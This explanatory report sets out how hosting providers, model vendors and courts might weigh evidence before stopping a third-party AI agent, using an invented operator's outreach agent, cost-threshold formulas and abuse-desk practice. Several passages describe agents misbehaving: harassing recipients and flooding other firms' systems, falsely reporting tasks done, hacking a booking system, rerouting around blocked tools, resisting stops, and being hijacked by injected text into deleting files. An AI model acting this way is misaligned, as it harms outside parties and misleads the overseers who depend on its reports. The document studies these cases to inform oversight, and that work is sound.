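# Evidentiary standards for shutting down autonomous AI agents run by third parties

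## Who can stop an AI agent and what has to be proved

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, such as sending email, browsing websites, running commands or calling other companies' software. When an agent does damage, those who can stop it are often outsiders: the company that rents out its server, the company that runs its model, the website where it has an account, or a court or regulator. An evidentiary standard for shutdown sets how much proof an outsider needs before acting. If the standard is too high, the harm continues while somebody collects evidence, but if it is too low, a lawful business can lose its service because of a mistaken or spiteful complaint.

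Lawmakers have given little guidance on where to set the evidentiary standard. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Of the 241 stops, private organisations made 76, mostly by withdrawing a system, and infrastructure companies made 34 by cutting one off. Agencies made 58, courts 41, and built-in technical stops were responsible for 32. Because the database collects things that went wrong and rarely includes harms that someone quietly averted, the 80% figure does not apply to AI in general.

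### The parts of a deployment

A shutdown should target an agent deployment, which is one running instance of an agent, or a group of them, with its model access, tools, accounts and servers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to a running process on a computer. Proof has to concern the instance because thousands of people may use the same model and agent software, each with their own tools and history, and one person's instance can misbehave while the rest do not.

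Fernhill is an invented company that sells booking software to small clinics. It is the operator of an AI agent, meaning that it starts the agent and holds its accounts. It installs open-source agent software on a rented server, pays a model vendor for access to a language model, and gives the agent a mailbox, a text-messaging account and a profile on a business social network. The agent answers support email and is instructed to win back as many former customers as it can. For three weeks it writes polite notes. Then messages that appeal to guilt get more replies, so the agent sends more of them to the same people at night, and then to their colleagues. To find new contact details, it also queries other firms' booking systems thousands of times an hour, and two of those systems become very slow. Nobody at Fernhill asked for this or has noticed it.

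*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, describes much the same faults: a customer-retention agent that escalates into harassment, and a price-monitoring agent that floods another company's interface. It is also realistic for several companies to each supply part of an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test of agents built on the open-source package OpenClaw. The agents ran on virtual machines rented from Fly.io, used Claude or Kimi models, and were connected to ProtonMail for email and Discord for chat. The companies supplying the machines, models, email and chat could each have withdrawn their part.

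| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (Fernhill) | Its own instructions, and logs of messages and tool use if it keeps them | The agent software, its permissions and its accounts | Orders and jobs already placed with other services |
| Model vendor | The text going into and out of the model, tied to an account | That account's access to the model | The agent software, with instructions already issued |
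| Hosting provider | The customer's account and the traffic to and from the server | The server | A copy on another company's server |
| Platform (mail service, social network) | What the account sends and posts there | The account | The agent's other accounts and channels |
| Person or firm on the receiving end | The harm itself, and the sender's account or address | Its own door, by blocking the sender | Everything aimed at other people |
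| Court or regulator | What others bring to it | Nothing directly; it must order another party to act | Whatever the order does not cover |

No party in this table can see everything that happened. The victim sees the harmful act but not the vendor account behind it, while the vendor sees model calls linked to an account but not what the agent did with the answers. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Even Fernhill has only a partial view. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits what an operator can inspect when a vendor hosts the model. The operator can log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway, but it cannot examine the model's internal workings, and the vendor may change the model while the operator is using it. If the operator runs an open model on its own machines, there is no vendor to ask.

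Perez explains that a model that "sends" an email only produces a request, and conventional software with access to the mailbox sends the message. Revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will therefore stop that software whatever the model produces. Perez counts six places where someone could halt an agent, down to the processors and the power supply, but a halt at any one of them leaves something running or some effect in place.

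Perez found that what was missing for autonomous systems was usually technical. In 30 of the 35 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, someone would have had to build the means to stop the system. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The finding has little bearing on Fernhill, where every company involved already has a working switch and lacks only a reliable reason for using it.

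### Four questions for any shutdown

Anyone thinking of stopping the outreach agent has to determine whether the harm is real, whether this deployment caused it, whether it is continuing or imminent, and whether a lesser measure would stop it.

Harm to the overloaded booking systems is easier to prove because their owners have logs with times and counts. Harassment takes more judgment, since some recipients dislike any marketing email and a competitor could invent a complaint. The agent's own account is poor evidence either way. Shapira and colleagues documented several cases in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, so Fernhill would learn little by asking its agent whether it had stopped writing to people.

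Causation means attribution, or linking a harmful action to the deployment and account responsible for it. A clinic manager who receives forty messages has a sender's address, but it might belong to a stolen mailbox. The network address behind the flood of queries might serve several customers of the same hosting provider. Attribution must also identify somebody who can answer for the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that agents are not legal entities and that some online services know their users only by pseudonym.

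The case for shutting down an agent, rather than seeking compensation, depends on whether the harm is continuing. If the agent sent its last hostile message a week ago and Fernhill has since rewritten its instructions, stopping it now protects nobody. But an hour without messages proves very little, because OpenClaw by default wakes an agent every thirty minutes to check for work and can also run scheduled jobs at set times. Perez also describes an assistant that drifts one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies stopping it. With Fernhill's agent, the evidence is in the pattern of its activity, specifically how fast the messages are multiplying and how many names remain on the list.

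A model vendor can try lesser measures, such as warning the operator or slowing the account down, before it suspends or terminates the account. Suspension is reversible and keeps the deployment's data, while termination closes the account for good. A hosting provider could limit outgoing traffic so that the other firms' booking systems recover while Fernhill's support email still goes out. But Perez notes that when somebody cuts off one tool, the program may retry, pick another tool or take another route. An agent blocked from sending text messages may turn to email, for example. Often the only way to find out whether a lesser measure works is to try it and watch, which is reasonable for a slow nuisance but much less so for something like an attack on a hospital.

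### How certain is certain enough

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty a decision-maker must reach before acting. American law has names for several of these standards.

Reasonable suspicion, the lowest of the usual standards, allows a police officer to make a brief investigative stop. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), a deputy checked a number plate, learned that the truck's owner had a revoked licence, and pulled the truck over without checking who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop. An officer needs a "particularized and objective basis" for suspecting the person stopped, but the inference can fall "considerably short" of 51% accuracy. Additional facts can remove the suspicion, as when the officer knows the owner is an elderly man but sees a young woman driving. Justice Kagan added in a concurring opinion that a bad enough record of failed stops by the same officer could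 also defeat it.

Probable cause, the standard for an arrest, is a higher standard. In Florida v. Harris, which Case Clips (2013) excerpts, the Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" and refused to put a number on it. The justices rejected a rule that would have required exhaustive records of a drug-sniffing dog's past performance in every prosecution. Whether probable cause must exceed 50% is less settled than many courts assume. Four justices wrote in Texas v. Brown (1983) that it need not, and lower courts have repeated this ever since, although a majority of the Court never endorsed it.

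Preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed it as the default standard in American civil cases in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, because it makes both sides share the risk of error about equally. The workers had argued for a stricter standard, partly because the employer controlled much of the evidence, but the Court was not persuaded. On this reasoning, the standard does not change for AI agents just because the operator and the model vendor hold most of the records.

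Clear and convincing evidence is an even stricter standard. Courts require it when a statute or the Constitution does, and occasionally when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual. The U.S. Supreme Court's examples were confining someone to a mental hospital, ending parental rights and taking away citizenship. Paying the person money later would not repair these losses.

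The proof against the outreach agent might build up in stages. Three strangers forward similar messages from the same mailbox, which is probably enough for reasonable suspicion. If the hosting provider then finds that Fernhill's server sent bursts of traffic at the minutes when the booking systems slowed, there is a fair probability that the deployment is responsible. If the model vendor finds drafts of the messages in a session tied to Fernhill's account, responsibility becomes more likely than not. Server logs that match each draft to a sent message, with no sign that anyone had stolen the account, would come close to clear and convincing proof. Each step takes time because it needs records from a different company.

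None of these standards binds a private company that is only enforcing its own terms. Hosting and model contracts often use the test "we reasonably believe" instead. Under this test, the company must hold the belief itself and should have grounds for it that an outsider would accept. The phrase does not specify what probability is required, who must produce the evidence, or whether a one-hour suspension needs less evidence than a permanent termination. The company is also the first to judge whether it has met this test.

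The EU AI Act contains a similar phrase. A business using a high-risk AI system must suspend that use when it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. Perez criticises rules of this kind because the regulated party decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Loose wording does let a provider act quickly, for example on the morning after it receives forty complaints about Fernhill. But it also lets a provider justify inaction when it would rather keep a paying customer.

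### Why agents are harder to judge than malware

Providers' established methods for dealing with malicious software only partly suit AI agents. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely through command servers, does nothing for the computers' owners, so shutting those servers down harms few honest people. Fernhill's agent answers support email from clinics that have done nothing wrong, and they would lose that service if it were shut down. An investigator also cannot recognise the agent by its code, as with a known virus, because many well-behaved users run the same package.

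The operator may also have meant no harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Testing the model beforehand would not reliably prevent such behavior. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines a model with particular tools and surroundings.

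An outsider may also have hijacked the agent using only text. A web page or an email can contain instructions, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its owner. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The weakness that lets outsiders hijack an agent can therefore also let them shut it down wrongfully.

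The remaining difficulty is that an operator can restart the program on another server within minutes. Chocron and colleagues note that a single operator may run many agents at once and that one task can start several sessions, so evidence that ties harassment to one server may cover only one copy. Active resistance by the system itself is rarer in the record. Perez found it in two of the 1,213 incidents, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. But only about a tenth of those incidents involved autonomous systems, and half date from 2024 or earlier, so the count is weak evidence that agents running now rarely resist.

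### Intent and causation

Fernhill's agent could be harassing people for any of three reasons. The harm may be unintended, because Fernhill set a careless goal. The agent may be hijacked, because a hostile reply in its mailbox told it to write to everyone at a clinic every hour. Or the operator may be malicious and may have built the agent to harass people. Chocron and colleagues class hijacking as unintentional harm, since the operator did not want the outcome. For shutdown decisions, it is better to treat hijacking separately because it needs a different remedy. Rewording the agent's goal would not remove the hostile text from its mailbox.

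The recipient of forty messages in a night cannot tell which of these is happening and does not need to. Stopping the harm requires proof that the deployment is causing it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's staff stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. Intent matters mostly in later legal proceedings. A prosecutor who charges Fernhill's managers with a crime must prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, and for many offences that includes proving what they meant to do. A civil suit may turn on negligence instead. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault), which would leave claimants to show negligence. A provider has no good reason to wait for proof of intent or negligence before suspending an account.

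Intent does matter at one earlier point, when choosing a lesser measure. A phone call to Fernhill would probably end the harassment within the hour, since a company trying to win customers back has every reason to stop insulting them. The same call would prompt a fraudster to move to another vendor. The owner of a hijacked agent will cooperate, but restarting the agent with the same mailbox may cause the same trouble again. The model vendor is in the best position to tell these cases apart, because the operator's standing instructions normally pass through the model. A warning is worth trying first if those instructions are to "win back lapsed customers", but not if they are to "keep writing until she pays".

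## How much certainty each measure requires

How sure a provider needs to be before it stops Fernhill's agent depends on how much harm would result from stopping a harmless agent or leaving a harmful one running. An unjustified hour-long pause is an annoyance, but deleting three years of a company's records because of a false complaint might ruin the company.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the deployment is causing the harm, L the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the stop if it is not. A provider that stops the agent is wrong with probability 1 − p, so stopping costs (1 − p) × C on average. Leaving the agent running costs p × L on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

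p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the same as preponderance of the evidence. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses that figure to decide which security alerts a company's staff should escalate.

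Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer about when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

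Pauker and Kassirer measured the benefit of treatment as the difference between treating and not treating someone who really is ill, which means subtracting the harm from side effects. L must also be a net figure. Even if Fernhill's agent is harassing people, the harm to the clinics from losing support email must be subtracted from L.

A provider can also count the same uncertainty twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) found a similar error where doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is causing $12,000 of damage, which makes the expected harm $3,600. If the provider enters $3,600 as L and then multiplies by 30% again, it gets $1,080 and will be far too slow to act. Doubts about whether the harm is real and whether this deployment caused it belong in p.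 Doubts about whether the harm will continue, or whether a milder measure would end it, belong in L.

### Judge Posner's formula and its critics

American judges face the same choice when somebody asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party before a trial has settled who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd*, a federal appeals court decision, told judges to grant one only if

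P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Replacing Hp with L and Hd with C gives the inequality derived above.

The dispute began when a small manufacturer of surgical staplers cut off its American distributor. A trial judge ordered the manufacturer to honour the contract until the case was decided. Under Posner's approach, only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm that a payment after trial would not make good. The distributor's loss qualified mainly because the manufacturer was close to bankruptcy and might never pay. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction proved mistaken, which made Hd smaller. The appeals court let the injunction stand.

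Judge Swygert, dissenting in the same case, noted that the majority never put a number on P, Hp or Hd. He thought the formula would give judges a false sense of security and lawyers a reason to "dust off their calculators". The manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, and Swygert also doubted that the bond was adequate, arguing that no bond could measure the value of a destroyed company. The same concern applies to a small operator whose whole business runs through one suspended account.

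Other lawyers were harsher. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called the attempt to quantify procedure an abomination. A concurring judge in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* dismissed the formula as dictum, a remark that does not bind later courts, and noted that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional test. But Posner had presented the formula as a summary of that test and disclaimed any "quantitative straitjacket".

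Brooks (2023) objects to weighing harms differently before trial than after it. In his view, a judge who is unsure of the law should make a best guess and choose the remedy that follows from it. This argument has less force for a hosting provider, whose uncertainty is mostly about facts that someone can look up within hours.

The most damaging objection comes from Douglas Laycock, whom Bray (2026) quotes at length in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*. Laycock argues that harm, even in theory, is a range of possible developments, each with its own probability, rather than a single number. He would have judges sort claims roughly into strong, weak and wholly uncertain, and harm into severe, some and none. Whether such rough sorting is precise enough for a provider depends on how far apart C and L are, and they are very far apart for the mildest and harshest measures.

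### From a warning to deletion

The measures open to a provider differ in how much they stop and in how easily the provider can undo them.

| Measure | What it stops | If the provider is wrong | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | Nothing, unless the operator acts | Fernhill spends an hour checking | Nothing to undo |
| Rate-limit | Traffic or messages above a cap | Slow replies on busy days | Lift the cap |
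| Cut outbound network access | New messages and queries from that server | Support email stops, and the agent may lose its remote model too | Reconnect the server |
| Revoke credentials | Whatever the agent did with that password or key | Other programs sharing the key fail as well | Issue new keys |
| Suspend with state preserved | All work on that server or account | A full outage, with the data intact | Resume |
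| Terminate | The same work, permanently | Fernhill must move its business elsewhere and may lose data | Open a new account and rebuild |
| Delete | Any restart from the stored data | Records are gone, including those that might clear Fernhill | Impossible without a backup |

The order is only approximate. Revoking a key that runs a company's whole website can do more damage than suspending one server.

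Incident responders already start with the reversible measures. Microsoft describes a staged response to AI incidents that begins with blocking known-bad inputs, applying filters and restricting access, because engineers cannot always verify a change in a model's behaviour immediately. AI Investigations (2026), a short playbook for on-call responders, advises them to "Cut the hands, not the brain": first revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses, then freeze the process without killing it. A frozen process can no longer act, but investigators can still examine its working memory.

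*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) matches measures to evidence more formally. It deals with employees who may be misusing a company's systems, and its four possible responses are to do nothing, monitor, escalate or suspend access. A low-risk user gets no response, and an isolated anomaly at medium risk leads only to monitoring. If the medium-risk signals look coordinated, the system takes the median of the recommendations from a committee of decision-makers. At high risk it takes the harshest recommendation, so a single member can cause a suspension. This rule is tolerable because the company can reverse a suspension, but it would be reckless if the possible responses included deletion.

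### A one-hour pause and a deletion

Suppose Fernhill's agent is about to send another burst of queries to a booking system that dozens of clinics use. A crash on a working morning would cost the clinics $50,000, and an hour's pause would give the system's owners time to block the traffic. If the accusation is false, the pause leaves some support email unanswered, which costs Fernhill $500. The threshold for pausing the agent is therefore 500 / 50,500, or about a 1% chance that the accusation is true.

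Now suppose the provider has suspended the agent and preserved its state, and is considering deleting everything. Fernhill would lose customer records worth $200,000. Since the agent is already off, deletion would prevent only about $1,000 of further harm, from the chance that somebody restarts it with the old contact list. The threshold is 200,000 / 201,000, or 99.5%. Even strong evidence that the agent harassed people might not meet it.

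The deletion threshold is so high partly because suspension has already prevented nearly all the harm. When calculating L for any measure, a provider should count only the harm it would prevent beyond what the milder available measures would. Comparing deletion with doing nothing would credit deletion with all the harm that suspension had prevented, making the threshold look much lower than it is.

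The two examples also show the limits of Laycock's and Swygert's objections. Even if the $50,000 estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the threshold for the pause stays between 0.1% and 9%. Doubling the value of Fernhill's records moves the deletion threshold only from 99.5% to 99.75%. Rough figures are good enough when the threshold is very low or very high. They are much less useful for a measure such as cutting off a server's network access for two days, where C and L may be similar. If both are $10,000, the threshold is 50%, but if C is really $20,000, it is 67%.

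Errors in p also lead to worse decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies language models that must decide whether to carry out a decision or pass it to a human. It proves that a decision-maker whose probability estimates are off by a fixed amount in effect applies a threshold shifted by the same amount, and that a shift in either direction raises the expected loss. A provider that overestimates the probability of guilt by 20 percentage points and means to act at 60% actually acts at 40%. With a threshold of 1%, overestimating by one point would lead it to pause everyone. Nobody can judge complaints that precisely, so in practice a 1% threshold means pausing on any report backed by some checkable fact.

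### What waiting costs

So far the provider has had to decide at once, but it can often wait and learn more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Fernhill's agent is causing $2,000 of harm an hour, and that conclusive proof either way will take six hours. If the provider waits, the expected harm in the meantime is 0.3 × $12,000, or $3,600, and after that it makes no mistake. If it stops the agent immediately, the expected cost of error is 0.7 × C. Waiting is better only if 0.7 × C is more than $3,600, or C is more than about $5,100.

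The comparison excludes harm after the sixth hour, because the provider would prevent it either way. The earlier threshold therefore still applies, but L now counts only the harm done during the wait. Even a very large potential harm does not justify an immediate stop if very little of it would happen before the proof arrives.

If Fernhill is innocent, pausing its agent for the full six hours would cost it $3,000, at $500 an hour. That is less than $5,100, so the provider should pause the agent now and investigate during the pause. Termination would cost about $200,000, so the provider should wait for the proof before terminating the agent.

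The answer depends heavily on how quickly proof arrives. If the model vendor can match the messages to its logs in one hour, waiting is better whenever C exceeds about $860. Growing harm strengthens the case for stopping immediately. If the agent does $2,000 of damage in the first hour and the damage doubles each hour after that, the six-hour total is $126,000, and an immediate stop is justified unless a mistake would cost more than $54,000. Evidence is also seldom as conclusive as the example assumes, and a provider that will still be unsure after six hours gains less by waiting.

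Bray treats this kind of learning as a separate consideration for judges, alongside the downsides of acting and of doing nothing. He recommends orders that expire on a set date, with agreed milestones for review, and suggests that a court could switch an injunction on and off at intervals to observe the effects. A hosting provider can do this easily. If the booking systems recover whenever Fernhill's agent pauses and slow down again whenever it resumes, the provider learns something about causation that it could not have learned from complaints. The test works less well for harassment, since an hour without any might be chance.

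Bray also warns of lock-in, in which a judge who announces a view early tends to stick to it. A support team that has suspended a customer has a similar reason to keep believing it was right. Making pauses expire unless someone renews them with fresh evidence would help.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 complaints, each with a 1% chance of being true, and pauses all 1,000 deployments. With the figures from the one-hour pause, it prevents $500,000 of harm from the ten guilty agents and imposes $495,000 of losses on 990 innocent operators. The result is a net gain of $5,000, but the innocent operators are worse off and the formula includes no compensation for them.

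One response is to give some losses extra weight, as Djulbegovic and colleagues do for patients who mind the harms of a treatment more than the illness. If wrongful stops count double, the threshold for the pause rises to about 2%. Compensation would be fairer, and courts use bonds to provide it. Bray describes the reverse, in which a defendant avoids an injunction by posting money to cover the plaintiff's losses. Fernhill could make a similar offer to the owners of the booking systems, but it would be harder to compensate the clinic manager who got forty messages in a night.

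Some harms have no sensible price, such as a death or the publication of somebody's medical records. If a provider treats L as infinite for these harms, the threshold falls to zero and any accusation justifies a stop. A malicious competitor could then stop an agent just by alleging something terrible. Bray proposes that judges refuse an injunction, however severe the threatened harm, unless the plaintiff has raised a serious question on the merits. A provider could likewise require some verifiable evidence, such as a message header or a server log, before it pauses an agent.

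A pause can also be dangerous. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can release heat and pressure that the running process kept in check. Suppose an agent that handles a hospital's payments is losing $5,000 an hour to theft, and stopping it would strand $20,000 of legitimate payments an hour. The stranded payments are a loss whether or not the accusation is true, and they exceed the theft, so L, as a net figure, is negative. Even complete certainty would not justify a full stop. The provider would need a narrower measure, such as blocking the one account that receives the stolen money.

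Preparation can change these numbers. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going through an AI interruption, enough to triage patients or authorise payments, so that a stop would do less harm. He also suggests a compulsory delay before certain actions become final, such as holding a transfer before it settles. Less of the harm would then become permanent during an investigation, which would make waiting for proof less damaging too.

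The last difficulty is that the provider applies the formula only to its own costs. Suppose deleting Fernhill's account would lose the provider $200 in fees, and the $1,000 of further harm would reach the provider as complaints and legal bills. The provider's threshold would be 200 / 1,200, or about 17%, but the threshold is 99.5% when Fernhill's records are counted. A provider that pays nothing for wrongful stops will stop customers too readily. If the harm instead falls entirely on strangers and the provider loses only the fee, it has no financial reason to stop anyone, however strong the evidence.

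## Judging reports of harm from outsiders

An abuse report is a notice to a provider that something on its service is causing harm. It often comes from a stranger, and it is usually the provider's first evidence for p, the probability that the accusation is true. Suppose Fernhill's hosting provider receives three reports in one morning. The clinic manager forwards two of her forty messages. A booking company attaches server logs that contain an address on the provider's network. An anonymous sender writes only that Fernhill is running a rogue AI and should be taken offline. The provider has to decide which report to open first, what to check, and when to tell Fernhill.

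### Receipt and completeness

Hosting companies have a common routine for handling outside reports. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights spam and malware, recommends in its *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015) that they keep a public "abuse@" mailbox and acknowledge each report with a ticket number and a copy of the complaint. It also recommends a searchable ticket system, because several people often report the same problem. Without one, Fernhill's provider might not notice that the clinic manager and the booking company are complaining about the same customer.

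The next step is to check that the report contains enough information to assess. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting providers to accept electronic notices of illegal content from anyone. The reporting form must let senders include an explanation of why the content is illegal, the content's exact location, their name and email address, and a statement of good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. People who report child sexual abuse material need not give a name. The provider must confirm receipt and tell the sender what it decided.

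If a notice would let a diligent provider recognise that content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination", the law treats the provider as knowing about the content. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it online can lose its protection from liability.

Article 16 covers "specific items of information", which suits a phishing page better than an agent. Someone can link to a threatening post by Fernhill's agent on a social network. A flood of queries leaves the provider's network and causes damage elsewhere, so the booking company would probably have to rely on the provider's acceptable-use policy instead.

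Registrars, which sell domain names, work under a different test. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, has required them to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware, botnets or certain related abuse. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* explains that evidence is actionable when it is enough to reasonably determine that such abuse is occurring. A good phishing report, for example, includes the page's full address and a screenshot showing which bank it imitates. If a report falls short, the registrar must still investigate and should consider relevant information it can access, such as the account's history.

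That last duty would make sense for agents too. Victims see so little of a deployment that a provider demanding complete proof would turn nearly all of them away. But the person reporting harm has to cooperate. In April 2024, ICANN staff closed 1,711 complaints of all kinds without contacting any registrar or registry, in some cases because the complainant had not answered a request from ICANN (*Contractual Compliance Report*, 2024).

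Neither the Article 16 list nor ICANN's phishing example includes the time of the event. A phishing page usually stays up long enough for someone to check it, but a burst of queries ends within minutes, and hosting companies reassign addresses between customers. A log entry marked 02:14 with no time zone could refer to any of two dozen moments. A usable report from the booking company would therefore give the start and end of each burst with the time zone, the source and destination addresses, and the unedited log lines, since nobody can check "thousands of requests" against a traffic record. It would also describe how someone else could observe the same activity and what harm resulted, such as failed bookings at eleven clinics for 25 minutes.

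### Ranking by severity

M3AAWG sorts complaints into five levels, from critical to very low. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, are high priority and spam is low, so the booking company's complaint would rank above the clinic manager's. But "offensive or harmful content" is critical, so if a clerk labelled her forty messages as harassment rather than spam, her complaint would rank above the booking company's.

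M3AAWG warns against applying the levels mechanically. A massive spam campaign may deserve attention before the command server of a dormant botnet, and staff should also consider who sent the report and how much the abuse damages the provider's reputation. M3AAWG's older guide, *Abuse Desk Common Practices*, reports that most members handle police requests first, then requests from their own legal departments, then malicious activity, then spam.

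Reports about agents are better ranked by the harm that will occur while they wait than by the label on the complaint, which is a poor guide to that harm. Harassment that doubles every hour should be reviewed before a steady flood that the victim has already blocked, whatever their labels.

### Verification, notice and deadline

Under M3AAWG's procedure, the host confirms that a complaint is valid, tells the customer how to fix the problem, and cites the contract term at issue. The host then allows time for a fix and checks that it worked. A customer who does not respond faces suspension and, if the abuse continues, termination. Accounts opened fraudulently are an exception, because a warning would help the fraudster prepare. EU law separately requires hosts to give customers reasons for a suspension, but hosts need to identify the reporter only where strictly necessary, which matters to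 a clinic manager who fears more messages.

ICANN gives two examples of verification. In one, a registrar receives a report that a domain imitates a large bank. It finds a fake login page and no other content, sees that a new customer bought the domain five days earlier, and suspends the domain within two business days. In the other, the phishing page sits on a subdomain of a car dealership chain that has used its domain for three years. The registrar confirms the phishing but concludes that somebody probably broke into the site. Suspension would cut off the whole chain's email and websites, so the registrar instead notifies the owner within three business days and sets a deadline for removing the page. The evidence of phishing is equally good in both cases, but the responses differ because suspension would do more harm in the second.

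Some providers respond to reports by checking the customer's identity rather than the reported conduct. SIDN's *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025* describes how the registry for Dutch domain names investigated about 4,500 reports by asking registrants to confirm their identity. The registry disabled 3,600 domains whose owners did not. The check is quick and works well against fraudsters who use false names. It would not stop Fernhill's agent from writing to people, because Fernhill is a real company and would confirm its identity within minutes.

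Neither M3AAWG nor ICANN sets a fixed deadline for the customer to reply. A provider can derive one by comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a wrongful suspension. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the accusation is true, the harm is $500 an hour, and a wrongful suspension would cost Fernhill $3,000. Waiting for Fernhill's reply then costs $250 an hour on average, while suspending at once costs $1,500 on average. If the reply will settle the matter, the longest deadline worth offering is six hours. If the harm were $50 an hour, the longest deadline would be 60 hours.

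Escalation can also mean widening the investigation. Realtime Register, a domain registrar in an ICANN working group, reports that the group is discussing whether actionable evidence about one domain should justify investigating others. The same question arises when one operator runs twenty agents. Proof against one is a good reason to investigate the rest, but suspending all twenty would need evidence about each, or about something they share, such as their instructions.

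If a provider ignores a report, the reporter can also escalate to the company that connects the provider to the internet, a blocklist, or a body with power over the provider. According to ICANN (2024), its enforcement of the new duty led to the suspension of 2,528 domains and the disabling of 328 phishing sites in the first two months.

### What one hosting company did with 1.3 million reports

Outsiders can rarely see whether a provider follows this routine. In September 2020, Dutch investigators raided a hosting company long reputed to shelter criminals and copied its records. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, NDSS security conference, February 2026) analyses the company's abuse mailboxes and customer database without naming it.

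The records contained 1,309,540 abuse reports over nine years and 9,227 notices to customers. The researchers sorted the reports by keyword, and this gave the right category for 95% of a hand-checked sample. They matched a notice to a report when both were in the same ticket. For notices that the company had logged separately, they looked for reports about the same address in the preceding two weeks. They could link only 34,240 reports, or 2.6%, to a notice. Copyright complaints made up 77% of all reports and almost never led to a notice. Without them, the linked share rises to 9.7%.

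| Kind of report | M3AAWG priority | Reports | Followed by notice | Median hours to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 |
| Botnet command servers, denial of service | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 |
| Malware, phishing, password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 |
| Port scanning, comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 |
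| Copyright and trademark | Varies by country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 |
| All reports, including unclassified | | 1,309,540 | 2.6% | 48.0 |

The company usually had the information it needed to contact the customer but did not do so. About 87% of the reports contained one of its addresses, and its records tied 99.7% of those to a customer.

The response to a report depended heavily on who sent it. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists that mail systems use to reject email, got a notice for 84% of its botnet reports and 60% of its spam reports. Netcraft and PhishLabs, which companies pay to get phishing pages removed, got one for 72% and 54% of their phishing reports, respectively. Fail2Ban, a program that protects servers from password guessing and can report the source automatically, sent at least 57,562 reports and rarely got a response. One operator of decoy servers reported comment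 spam 30,467 times and never got a response.

Bijmans and colleagues attribute much of this to the pressure a reporter could exert. Spamhaus may first list one address, then the surrounding range, then the provider's entire network. In 2011 it listed the company's entire network, and the company complained to the customer responsible that thousands of people could no longer send email. The company also acted on complaints that came through Level 3, a network it depended on for its connection. Spam therefore got more attention than phishing, although M3AAWG ranks spam lower.

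Netcraft is better evidence that careful reporting can work without such a threat. It vetted its reports, supplied details and checked later whether the page was still up. But the company also had a mail folder called "Ignore - Netcraft fakeshop" with 2,653 messages in it, so it did not trust Netcraft on every subject. Format also mattered. Only 16% and 24% of reports from two national hotlines for child abuse material led to notices, compared with 94% of reports submitted through the company's own takedown website. Government pressure was rising at the same time, so the website may not explain the whole difference.

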